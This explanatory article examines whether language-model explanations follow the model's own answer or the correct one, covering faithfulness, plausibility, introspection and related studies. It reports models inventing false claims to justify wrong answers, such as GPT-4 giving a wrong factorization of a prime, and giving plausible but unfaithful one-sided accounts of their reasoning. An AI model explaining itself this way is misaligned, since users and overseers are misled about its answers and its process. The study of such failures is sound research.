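# Language-model explanations that follow the model's own answer rather than the correct one

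## How a language model answers a question and explains its answer

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by running a language model repeatedly, adding a small piece of text each time. People use them to answer questions and sort documents into categories, and often then ask why the model gave the answer it did. The model usually gives reasons. An explanation that the model writes when the answer is already in the text is called a post-hoc explanation. It usually supports that answer, whether or not the answer is right.

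A language model's explanation of its answer can be judged on whether its claims about the world are true, whether it supports the answer, and whether it matches the process that produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. An explanation can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Knowing how a model generates text helps explain these differences, because it produces explanations in the same way as answers.

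### One token at a time

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model's context is the text it can use at a given moment: the developer's instructions, the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, and what the model has written so far of its current reply.

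Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, break down the generation of a single token. The model turns each token in the context into a vector (a list of numbers), and many layers of arithmetic then update these vectors. Through an operation called attention, the vector at each position takes in information from the positions before it, so the vector at the last position, h, can reflect the whole context. The model compares h with a learned vector w_i for every token i in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, in which b_i is a learned constant:

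z_i = w_i · h + b_i

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. A component called the decoder then picks one token. A greedy decoder always picks the most probable token, while a sampling decoder picks one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model adds the chosen token to the context and repeats the calculation for the next one.

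Suppose a dataset of film reviews contains the line "The plot is thin, but I could not look away", and the people who built the dataset marked it as positive. "Positive" is the review's gold label, the answer that the dataset counts as correct. Someone asks a model whether the review is positive or negative. Each label is a single token, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.55 and "positive" 0.45. The model's prediction is whichever label it outputs.

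The two raw scores differ by only 0.2, but a greedy decoder will always output "negative", which is the wrong answer. A sampling decoder will output "negative" in roughly 55 runs out of 100 and "positive" in the rest. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "negative" rises to about 0.60, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to about 0.53.

The only intended randomness is in the decoder's draw. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the probabilities stay fixed if the model's weights (its learned numbers), the context and the numerical conditions stay fixed. In practice, numerical conditions vary a little, because a graphics processor that handles several requests at once may add up numbers in a different order, with different rounding. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times on four open-weight models and compared the token probabilities. About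 90% of the probabilities they tracked moved by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% moved by as much as 5%. The larger shifts were in tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, where several tokens are plausible. The 0.55 in the film review example is in this range, so it would probably vary slightly between runs.

Apart from this variation, the tokens in the context determine the state from which the model continues. Most systems cache the intermediate results that attention needs, to avoid recomputing them for each new token. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes two phases, in which the system first fills this cache from the input and then uses it to generate the reply. The cache is also computed from the tokens. It keeps results from the position at which the model was computing probabilities for "negative" and "positive", and later steps can use those results. But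 it holds no record of the sampling step except the resulting token. If "negative" is in the context, the next calculation runs the same way whether the decoder picked that token at random, the decoder chose it as the most probable one, or a person typed it.

This account covers models that write from left to right, one token at a time. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describe these as the dominant models today. They also discuss diffusion language models, an emerging alternative that works on a whole sequence at once. An account of those models would need to treat "before" and "after" the answer differently.

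### The explanation as a sample

Now suppose that the model has answered and must say why. Let x stand for the input (the review and the instructions), ŷ for the prediction and e for the explanation. The model writes e token by token, and each token depends on the input, the prediction and the part of the explanation that already exists:

p(e | x, ŷ) = Π_i p(e_i | x, ŷ, e_1, …, e_(i−1))

The explanation that a user reads is one of a great many possible samples from this distribution. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of 20 tokens, though nearly all of them are gibberish with negligible probability.

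The gold label, y, appears nowhere in the formula. Once the weights, the input and the prediction are fixed, adding the gold label changes nothing:

p(e | x, ŷ, y) = p(e | x, ŷ)

The model doesn't have access to the gold label when it writes its explanation, so it would produce the same range of explanations if a second dataset labeled the same review "negative". The gold label can still matter indirectly. Labels like it may have shaped the weights during training, and a review that most people would call positive contains words that suggest that answer, which is presumably why "positive" gets as much as 0.45.

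In the film example, if the decoder draws "negative", a likely explanation is, "The reviewer calls the plot thin, which is a criticism of the film's story." If it draws "positive", a likely explanation is, "Although the plot is thin, the reviewer could not look away, which shows that the film was gripping." The review, the weights and the gold label are the same in both cases. Only one token differs before the explanation begins, and the model had assigned the two candidates almost equal probabilities.

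Neither continuation is certain. The model may also generate an explanation that starts from "negative" and then retracts it, or one that mentions both halves of the review without reaching a conclusion. Experiments are needed to measure the probability of each, which can differ between models.

Sarkar (2024) points out in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model produces its explanation by next-token prediction, whether the user asks for it along with the answer or in a later message. Asking for both at once can also affect the answer, because the request for reasons is in the context from the start. Sarkar's much stronger conclusion, that language models cannot explain themselves, does not follow from next-token prediction alone. It also requires the premise that the model cannot access facts about how it computed its answer when it writes the explanation.

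### Answer first or explanation first

A model can also write its explanation before its answer. The distinction between the two orders goes back to *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), a paper on natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Camburu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to add explanations to an existing dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, and showed them each pair's gold label, the answer recorded as correct.

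In their predict-then-explain system, a classifier chose a label and another component wrote the explanation, with a label inserted as its first word. The researchers inserted the gold label during training and the classifier's predicted label during testing. When they graded the explanations by hand, they counted only cases with a correct prediction, because they expected that the system would not produce a correct explanation for an incorrect label. In their explain-then-predict system, one network wrote an explanation from the two sentences, and a second network chose the label after reading only that explanation.

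Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, applied both orders to a pretrained language model, an early version of GPT, using multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In one version, the prompt gave the question and the options and ended with "commonsense says", and the model continued with an explanation. In the other, the prompt also gave the answer and ended with "because". They called the first order reasoning and the second rationalization, using the second term only to name the order. Rationalization ordinarily means giving reasons that support an answer but did not produce it, and the order alone does not show whether a particular explanation does that.

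Both projects trained their answer-first systems on examples in which the answer was always the gold label, followed by a person's attempt to justify it. Rajani and colleagues asked their crowdworkers, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?", although the "predicted output" was the gold label. A system trained on such examples learns to justify the label it is given and gets hardly any practice in disputing it. This does no harm when the label is correct, but at test time the system's own prediction takes the label's place in the text, and nothing marks it as less reliable.

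Recent work has kept the distinction and added a name. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, define predict-then-explain as generating a prediction and then an explanation conditioned on it, and explain-then-predict as the reverse. They note that the second later became known as chain of thought, which is reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, write the two orders simply as the answer joined to the explanation and the explanation joined to the answer. In terms of probability, the orders are:

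- predict-then-explain: p(ŷ | x) · p(e | x, ŷ)
- explain-then-predict: p(e | x) · p(ŷ | x, e)

A joint probability can be written in either form, but the choice has practical effects for a language model because the model has to generate one part before it computes the other, and because the two orders usually come with different prompts. The prompt often sets the order implicitly. For example, a prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) specifies a structured reply with a field for the answer, followed by a field for one to three sentences of explanation. A model that follows this format finishes its answer before it starts the explanation.

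If the model wrote its explanation before classifying the film review, it might begin "The reviewer finds the plot thin" or "The reviewer was gripped". That opening would be in the context when the model chose between "positive" and "negative", and the probabilities would probably no longer be 0.55 and 0.45. Siegel and colleagues observed that predictions conditioned on an explanation tend to be more confident.

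However, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) argue in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that a model that explains before it answers must still implicitly predict a label, since it needs something to explain. They compared a small model that learned to write only explanations with one that learned to produce both labels and explanations. A separate model then guessed the correct label from the explanations. On one set of commonsense questions, it was right 53% of the time using the first model's explanations and 62% using the second's. Learning to produce labels as well made the explanations more informative about the correct label.

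A model can also combine these orders by writing a chain of thought, giving its answer, and then explaining the answer when asked. The final explanation is still post-hoc. It can also depend on the chain of thought if the system has kept that text in the context. Otherwise, the model works from the question and the answer alone.

### How an answer gets into the context

So far, the decoder has drawn the answer in the context from the model's own probabilities, as it normally does in use. The answer therefore depends on the input, and the model seldom outputs and then explains a label to which it gives a probability of 0.01.

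An experimenter can instead write the answer into the model's turn and let the model continue. Anthropic calls this "prefill" in its developer documentation, and some of its models do not accept it. Prefilling "positive" in the film example gives the same context as drawing "positive" with the decoder, and therefore the same distribution of explanations. Prefilling also lets the experimenter choose an answer that the model would almost never have given. The model might then detect that it was unlikely to have written that answer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tested for this by telling a model that the researchers might have written the start of its response and asking it to judge whether they had.

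A third way is for a later message to attribute an answer to the model, as when a user writes, "You said this review was negative. Why?" The attribution may be true or false. The answer is then in the user's turn, whereas a prefill puts it in the model's turn. Chat systems mark who wrote each turn, so a model may respond differently to an answer the user reports than to one in its own turn.

Finally, someone can supply the gold label, as Camburu and colleagues and Rajani and colleagues did in training. Developers may do the same when they want a model to write explanations for a dataset whose answers they already know. The gold label y then replaces the prediction in the formula, and the explanation is a sample from p(e | x, y). Given "positive" for the film review, the model would probably write about a viewer who could not look away, even though it would have given "negative" a probability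 of 0.55 if asked for the answer.

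## What a faithful explanation is faithful to

Suppose the model answers "negative" to the film review and explains, "The reviewer calls the plot thin, which is a criticism of the film's story." A reader can ask whether this explanation is true, whether it is consistent with the prediction, how faithful it is and how convincing it is. Whether answer-following makes explanations less faithful is disputed, and separating these four properties makes the dispute easier to follow.

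### Four properties that come apart

In the film example, the explanation makes true claims, since the reviewer did call the plot thin and a thin plot is a fault. It is also consistent with the prediction, because a criticism is a reason to label a review negative. Anyone can check both points from the text, without knowing anything about the model.

Checking faithfulness requires facts about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. The film explanation is faithful if the remark about the plot pushed the model toward "negative". If the model had instead learned to answer "negative" whenever a review contains the word "but", the same explanation would be unfaithful, even though it would still be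 true, consistent with the prediction and convincing to most readers. An explanation can also be faithful when its claim is false and few readers would accept it. For example, a model that treated "thin" as praise might answer "positive" and explain that thin plots are a strength.

Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems that learn to write explanations from human examples, such as the one Rajani and colleagues built. This training favors text that resembles what a person would say, but it does not guarantee that the text matches the model's process. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reasoned. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

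A plausible explanation can give reasons that are factually wrong or that don't support the prediction, as Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju note in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024). Plausibility also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms that might convince a layperson but not a doctor, who would see that the reasoning is flawed.

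*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, or how useful an explanation is, as a separate dimension from faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical system to show why it should stay separate. The system explains its answers by highlighting random words in the input when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The highlights help users but have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

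### Explanations of right and wrong answers

Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against using gold labels to evaluate faithfulness, because people need explanations of incorrect predictions as well as correct ones. The film review's gold label is "positive", and the prediction and the explanation can each agree or disagree with it, which gives four combinations.

| Prediction | What the explanation argues for | Consistent with the prediction? | Supports the gold label? | Is it faithful? |
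|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" (right) | Positive: "The reviewer could not look away." | Yes | Yes | Yes, if that remark moved the model toward "positive" |
| "Positive" (right) | Negative: "The reviewer calls the plot thin." | No | No | Not as it stands, because it leaves out whatever favored "positive" |
| "Negative" (wrong) | Negative: "The reviewer calls the plot thin." | Yes | No | Yes, if that remark moved the model toward "negative" |
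| "Negative" (wrong) | Positive: "The reviewer could not look away." | No | Yes | Not as it stands, because it leaves out whatever favored "negative" |

All four explanations are true statements about the review, even the two that argue for the wrong label. A true explanation can therefore still lead a reader to a false conclusion by leaving out opposing evidence.

If the model wrongly answers "negative" because of the word "thin", an explanation that cites the thin plot accurately describes the mistake. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that a model can give an incorrect prediction and a faithful explanation of it. A developer would need this kind of explanation to fix the mistake.

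An explanation that argues for "positive" after the model has answered "negative" may warn the reader that the answer is doubtful. But it doesn't explain how the model reached "negative", so arguing for the correct label doesn't make it faithful. The model could explain the error and also correct it by writing, "I answered 'negative' because of the word 'thin', but 'positive' fits the review better."

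Counting how often explanations support the gold label therefore does not measure faithfulness. An explanation that supports the model's wrong answer can still be faithful, so anyone who claims that following the model's answer lowers faithfulness needs a further argument.

### The argument from the answer in the context

The argument starts from how the model generates its explanation:

1. The model writes its explanation with the answer already in the context.
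2. If a different answer had been there, the model would have given different reasons.
3. Therefore, the reasons do not show what produced the answer.

Step 1 is true of every post-hoc explanation by definition. Step 2 is an empirical claim that can be true for some models and questions and false for others. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model judged whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible. When "plausible" was option B, the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the experimenters swapped the options, the model again chose B, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws.

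In this example, a model gives opposite reasons for opposite answers. The example also suggests that the position of the options affected the answer, although neither explanation mentions it. But the prompt changed along with the answer, so the example does not isolate the effect of having a different answer in the context. A cleaner test would replace only the answer.

Step 3 follows from step 2 only if we assume that reasons which depend on the answer cannot also depend on whatever produced the answer. Without that assumption, only a weaker conclusion follows. Let s be the model's internal state just before it outputs a label. In the film example, s is the same whether the decoder draws "negative" or "positive", so if the two draws lead to different explanations, that difference cannot reflect a difference in s. Each explanation might still describe something real about s.

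### What a complete explanation of a near tie would include

One way to describe s is to measure how much each part of the review contributed to the answer. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) does this with Shapley values, a method from game theory. The Shapley value of a piece of input is the average change in the model's output when that piece is added to the different possible combinations of the other pieces.

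Take just two pieces of the film review, the remark about the plot and the remark about not looking away. Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.50 if it sees neither remark, 0.80 if it sees only the plot remark, 0.25 if it sees only the other one, and 0.55 if it sees both. The Shapley values for "negative" are then:

φ(plot) = ½ [(0.80 − 0.50) + (0.55 − 0.25)] = 0.30

φ(look away) = ½ [(0.25 − 0.50) + (0.55 − 0.80)] = −0.25

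The two values add up to 0.05, which raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.55. If the decoder draws "positive", the values for that label are −0.30 and 0.25, because the two labels' probabilities add up to one.

An explanation of "negative" that mentions only the thin plot omits the reviewer's fascination, which contributed almost as much, and an explanation of "positive" that mentions only the fascination omits the plot, which contributed slightly more. A faithful explanation would report the near tie, for example: "The thin plot counted toward 'negative', but the reviewer's inability to look away counted toward 'positive' almost as strongly, so the answer could have gone either way."

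When a model assigns two labels for a review almost equal probability and the decoder picks one by sampling, nothing in the review explains why the model output that one and not the other this time. The explanation should also mention the near tie if the decoder is greedy, because a small change to the review could have reversed the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation approximates the model's process and so must lose information, and they recommend grading faithfulness by degree. By that standard, how much a one-sided explanation loses depends on how likely the model was to answer differently. If the model had given "negative" a probability of 0.99, an explanation that mentioned only the plot would usually leave out much less of importance. The model might still have produced opposite reasons for "positive", as step 2 says, but it would rarely have given that answer.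 Near ties also seem to be only part of the problem. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, for two models, randomness in the answers accounted for less than half of what observers still failed to predict after reading the explanations.

### Objections to the argument

An explanation should vary with the answer it explains. "Why negative?" and "Why positive?" are different questions, and a model that gave the same reasons for both would have answered neither. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that many faithfulness tests assume that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. They infer that explanations of dissimilar decisions should be dissimilar.

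The Shapley values above support the objection too. An outside procedure calculates them from the model's probabilities and is not biased toward justifying the answer, yet they still change sign when the answer changes. So an explanation changing with the answer is not in itself a sign of unfaithfulness, and step 3 fails as stated.

However, the objection does not justify a one-sided explanation. The Shapley values for "negative" and "positive" have the same sizes, and both sets include both remarks, whereas a one-sided explanation drops one of them. The assumption about similar decisions also fails when a decoder samples, because the model can then make different decisions after the same calculation. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a similar problem for a related assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A single model can give different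 outputs for the same input, so matching predictions are a poor guide to matching reasoning.

Another objection is that the features that produced the answer may also shape the explanation. The review is still in the context when the model explains its answer, and the same weights process it. If the model associates thin plots with bad reviews, that association could raise the probability of "negative" and later of a sentence about the plot. The answer would then influence which features the model mentions, but those features would have affected the prediction.

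Some evidence fits this account. Siegel and colleagues inserted words into questions for 62 models and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned them. In larger models, mentions tracked more closely whether the inserted word had changed the answer, though larger models may just be better at guessing which words matter, as a well-informed outsider might be. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behavior slightly better than other models' explanations of the same answer, which is harder to explain by good guessing.

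These results concern averages, so a particular explanation can still be unfaithful. The imaginary model that responds to the word "but" has the whole review in its context when it explains itself, and it could easily write about the plot instead. The objection shows only that an explanation can both follow the model's answer and be faithful.

### Whether a model can report its own process

Sarkar would reject even this possibility. He contrasts explanations that a procedure computes from the model, such as Shapley values, with the text that a language model writes when asked for reasons. He calls that text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to explain. He thinks even "rationalization" overstates what the model does, since the word implies that the model has reflected on its output.

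His argument rests on the premise that the model has no access to how it computed its answer. He requires such access for an explanation to be faithful, which is a stricter standard than Jacovi and Goldberg's. They define faithfulness as accuracy, regardless of its source. A model without this access could still correctly infer, as an outsider could, that the word "thin" had moved it toward "negative".

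Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, separates these requirements. His criteria for introspection include:

- accuracy, meaning that the model's description of its internal state is correct;
- grounding, meaning that the description would change if the state were different;
- internality, meaning that the state affects the description by an internal route, so that the model is not just reading its own earlier output and drawing conclusions.

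A model's description of itself as a transformer (the usual design for language models) is accurate, but it may only repeat what the model learned in training. An explanation can likewise be faithful because it is accurate, even if it isn't grounded in the model's own workings.

The model probably also has access to its earlier calculation, because the cached results are still available. Lindsey tested whether models use these results. In one experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and then asked the model whether the word was intentional. The model normally answered that it was an accident. He then repeated the test, but added a pattern of activity that represents "bread" to the model's internal state at a point before the word appeared. This time the model tended to answer that the word was intentional. The visible text was the same in both versions,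 so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier internal state.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly among the models Lindsey tested. But in another experiment, these two models noticed and correctly named an artificially inserted concept only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings. Neither experiment tested whether a model can say why it chose one label over another. The results count against the claim that models never have access to their earlier states, but they give little reason to trust an ordinary explanation.

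Even with better introspection, a model could not look up whether the decoder chose between the two labels at random, because the cache does not record the sampling step. It might still be able to report that the labels were nearly tied.

Herrewijnen and colleagues call models' explanations of their own answers "questionably faithful" for three reasons. First, they repeat Sarkar's claim that models lack access to the process behind their answers, which Lindsey's results weaken. Second, they argue that asking for an explanation can alter the decision. This matters when the user asks for the explanation along with the question, but not when the model has already answered. Third, they note that biases, invented facts or a tendency to agree with the user can lead models to give coherent but misleading reasons. This concern is serious, but it shows only that some explanations are unfaithful.

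They also propose that people evaluate these explanations as arguments, not treat them as accounts of how the model reasoned. Sarkar similarly suggests that the system state that it cannot explain its own behavior and then offer arguments for and against its answer. For the film review, those arguments would probably mention both the thin plot and the reviewer's fascination. Sarkar intends them only as an aid to the user's judgment, but they would account for the near tie more fully than a one-sided explanation does.

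### Evidence that would decide between the two sides

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the usual tests of faithfulness cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because they measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together when someone edits its input. This is different from whether one explanation supports one prediction. In a typical test, a researcher inserts a word into the input. If the answer changes and the new explanation does not mention the word, the explanation fails. The test does not examine the calculation inside the model.

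In their view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might use separate parameters to produce its answers and its explanations and still be consistent. Passing a test is also provisional, since the next edit might expose an inconsistency. They compare such tests to a police officer questioning a suspect, and examining the model's internals to using a lie detector.

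They then ran existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks. For one version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, the share of explanations judged faithful on a single task ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the tests are designed to detect different failures and some apply only to chains of thought, but it still means that no single score can represent faithfulness.

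These tests measure a little more than self-consistency. If inserting a word changes the answer, the word had a causal effect on the process that produced the answer, even though the researcher observes that effect from outside. An explanation that omits the word therefore leaves out something that influenced the answer. Failing such a test is good evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is faithful.

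Parcalabescu and Frank offer a measure of their own, CC-SHAP, which compares how the parts of the input contribute to the prediction with how they contribute to the explanation. They divide each Shapley value by the sum of the absolute values, which gives a contribution ratio for each part:

r_j = φ_j / Σ_i |φ_i|

For an output of several tokens, CC-SHAP averages the ratios over the tokens. The score is the cosine similarity between the ratios for the prediction and those for the explanation. It is 1 if they are proportional to each other, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For post-hoc explanations, the average scores across models and tasks lay between −0.27 and 0.26, so the input contributed to answers and explanations in largely unrelated ways. The models were open ones from 2023 or earlier. CC-SHAP is not presented as a measure of faithfulness either.

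The near tie shows why they are right to be cautious. In the film example, the ratios for the prediction "negative" are 0.55 for the plot remark and −0.45 for the remark about not looking away. A one-sided explanation with ratios of 0.9 and 0.1 would score about 0.69, while a balanced explanation with ratios of 0.5 and 0.5 would score about 0.09. The explanation that reports the tie scores lower because the remark about not looking away lowered the probability of "negative" but raises the probability of any sentence that discusses it.

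A good test also has to rule out simpler ways of passing it. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, requires this of tests for language models that explain human decisions, and the same requirement applies to a model's explanations of its own answers. One alternative Wang wants to rule out is a narrator that receives the decision and writes plausible reasons for it. If a narrator that sees only the review and the word "negative" does as well on a test as the model's own explanation, the test has not shown that the explanation tracks the model's process. Wang suggests withholding or swapping the outcome to see whether the reasons change.

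In the film review example, a researcher could keep the model's internal state fixed and swap the label. Both sides expect the explanation to change, so a change alone would not settle the dispute. The researcher would need to check whether the model still mentions both remarks and gives them roughly the right weight, or omits the one that does not fit the new label.

The researcher could also do the opposite, keeping the review and the label fixed while altering the state s, as Lindsey did with "bread". Suppose the alteration weakens the influence that the word "thin" had on the label. The comparison is then between these two distributions, where do(s = s′) means that the researcher has set the state to a new value s′:

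p(e | x, ŷ) and p(e | x, ŷ, do(s = s′))

If the explanations stay the same across many alterations that would have changed the odds of "negative", the reasons come from the review and the label alone, and the argument from conditioning is largely right. If the model mentions the plot less often when "thin" had less influence, its explanations carry information about what produced the answer, as the objectors claim. The researcher would need to alter only the state that led to the label, because an alteration that also affected how the model later reads the review could change the explanation for reasons unrelated to the answer.

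Researchers could run a simpler check on any model that makes its token probabilities available. They could compare how often its explanations mention evidence for the other label when it gave its answer a probability of 0.55 and when it gave 0.99. Close questions also contain more conflicting evidence, so the researchers would need to compare the results with those of a narrator that sees the same questions and answers but not the probabilities.

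## Whether explanations argue for the model's answer or for the correct one

A reader can tell which answer an explanation argues for without testing whether the explanation is faithful. If explanations follow the model's answer, they should support its wrong answers at about the same rate as its right ones. They should often conflict with its wrong answers if they lean toward the gold label instead.

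### Why right answers cannot settle it

A correct prediction matches the gold label, so an explanation that supports one also supports the other. Suppose two models each classify 100 film reviews as positive or negative, and each gets 70 right. Model A always argues for its own prediction, and model B always argues for the gold label.

| Model and reviews | Explanations that support the prediction | Explanations that support the gold label |
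|---|---|---|
| Model A, all 100 reviews | 100% | 70% |
| Model B, all 100 reviews | 70% | 100% |
| Model A, only the 70 it got right | 100% | 100% |
| Model B, only the 70 it got right | 100% | 100% |

An evaluation that drops misclassified items keeps only the last two rows, where the models look identical. Camburu and colleagues dropped these items in their hand grading, as did Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) in *Are Self-Explanations from Large Language Models Faithful?* This can make sense when, for example, checking whether a system gives good reasons for labels known to be right. But the results cannot show whether explanations follow the model's answer or the correct one.

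Including the wrong answers may not be enough if a study reports only an overall average. Let a be the share of predictions that are right and c the share of all explanations that support the prediction. In the worst case, every explanation that fails to support its prediction belongs to a wrong prediction. The share of wrong predictions that their explanations support is therefore at least:

1 − (1 − c) / (1 − a)

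If a model is right 95% of the time and 96% of its explanations support its predictions, explanations might support as few as 20% of its wrong predictions. Results from a less accurate model are much more informative.

### False claims in defense of wrong answers

The film review contains true evidence for both labels, so a model can defend either one without making a false claim. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, chose questions for which this is impossible. They built three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

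- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (it always was);
- whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college (none had);
- whether a traveler could get from one city to another using a list of 12 one-way flights (it was never possible).

Anyone who defends a wrong answer to these questions has to invent something, such as a factorization of a prime number or a flight that is not on the list.

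The researchers tested ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) and GPT-4, using a greedy decoder. ChatGPT's first token was "yes" or "no" 98% of the time, and GPT-4's was 96% of the time. Both models were often wrong, and they gave a justification every time they were. GPT-4, for instance, answered that 9,677 is not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745. (That product is 9,685.)

Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false claims and asked the same model about them in a new session, without its original answer. GPT-4 now answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

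| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: wrong answers whose false claims it later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: wrong answers whose false claims it later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

(The 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators is the published figure, but the count printed beside it, 98 out of 153, works out to 64.1%.)

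Zhang and colleagues call this pattern hallucination snowballing, in which one hallucination, a false statement that a model generates as if it were true, leads to others. They suggest that it happens in two stages. First, the model answers in a single token, although these problems require a long series of dependent steps. They cite theoretical work indicating that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer cannot solve large enough problems of this kind while generating one token, so the model is bound to get some of them wrong. Second, the wrong "yes" or "no" stays in the context, and the text that follows has to support it to be coherent.

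The results suggest that models sometimes make false claims even when they have the relevant knowledge. GPT-4 usually rejected its own claim when the claim was presented without the question and answer that had led to it. Lack of knowledge may still explain many of ChatGPT's false factorizations, since ChatGPT rejected only 37% of them.

The prime-number results also have a weakness, because a tendency to answer "no" to questions about numbers could explain them. The wrong answer to the original question was "no", and the right answer to every follow-up question about a factor was also "no", so a model with this tendency would make the original mistake and then pass the check. The tendency cannot explain the flight and senator results, where the original mistake was "yes" and the model had to answer "no" to reject the claim. Even so, a better check would have included true claims, to test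 whether the model could tell them apart from false ones.

Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference. In a few cases, GPT-4 did generate text acknowledging its mistake and revising its answer. The percentages are dated because they describe two models from 2023 that answered immediately, whereas many current models write a chain of thought first.

### Agreement with the predicted label

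In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) directly measured agreement between explanations and predictions. They trained two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and T5 (3 billion), to classify toxic social media posts and explain the classification. The first task used the labels "hate", "offensive" and "normal"; the second separated explicit hate, implicit hate and non-hateful posts; and the third divided implicit hate into six types.

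They then had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judge whether each explanation was logically consistent with the predicted label. One of the researchers independently judged a random sample of 150 explanations and agreed with GPT-4o-mini almost every time. Across the tasks and training methods, GPT-4o-mini judged 96.4% to 99.6% of the explanations consistent with the predicted label.

This result is informative because the models made many mistakes. Their macro-F1 scores, which average performance over the categories, were mostly between 0.6 and 0.7. Macro-F1 is not the same as the share of correct answers, but these scores suggest that roughly a third of the predictions were wrong. Nghiem and colleagues do not report agreement separately for right and wrong predictions. With a = 0.67 and c = 0.964, the formula above implies that explanations supported at least 89% of the wrong predictions, so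 these models did not behave like model B.

However, this does not show that the explanations followed an answer already in the context, because the prompt asked for the explanation before the label. The two could agree because the model chose a label that fit its explanation, or because the same features of the post led to both.

Training probably contributed too. Nghiem and colleagues had each model write explanations for the correct label and for every incorrect one. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one text over another, to make it favor the correct label and its explanation. This discourages wrong labels, but the researchers had asked for explanations that fit the label in both the favored and the rejected texts, so the models had little opportunity to learn to argue against a label they were about to give.

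The check is also easy to pass because explanations in this format often name the label, as in one that ends by calling a post "an example of implicit hate". A judge can then match the labels without considering whether the reasons are good.

Llama and T5 rarely produced explanations that disagreed with their labels. When they did, Llama's explanations sometimes described negative or offensive content in a post that the model then labeled "normal", and T5's sometimes stated a label at the start and contradicted it by the end.

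### Rules that fit neither the data nor the predictions

A single label is easy to argue for because one reason is enough. A rule meant to cover many predictions is harder to get right, since anyone can apply it and compare the results. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for such rules in 20 tasks. Each prompt listed 60 points on a plane with their classes, arranged in patterns such as circles, spirals and checkerboards. The model had to classify other points and explain the rule it had used.

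The researchers drew the boundary between classes that each stated rule implied. They then judged whether the predictions and the rule resembled the true pattern. The number of tasks in each category was:

| | Explanation matches the data | Explanation does not match the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match the data | 6 | 4 |
| Predictions do not match the data | 0 | 10 |

In the six tasks where the predictions, explanation and truth all matched, the explanation could have been following either the predictions or the truth. It is more informative that the model never described a pattern correctly after misclassifying the points. This should have happened in some tasks if explanations followed the truth independently of the predictions. The evidence is weak, though, because there were only 20 tasks and because a model that can describe a pattern can probably also use it to classify points.

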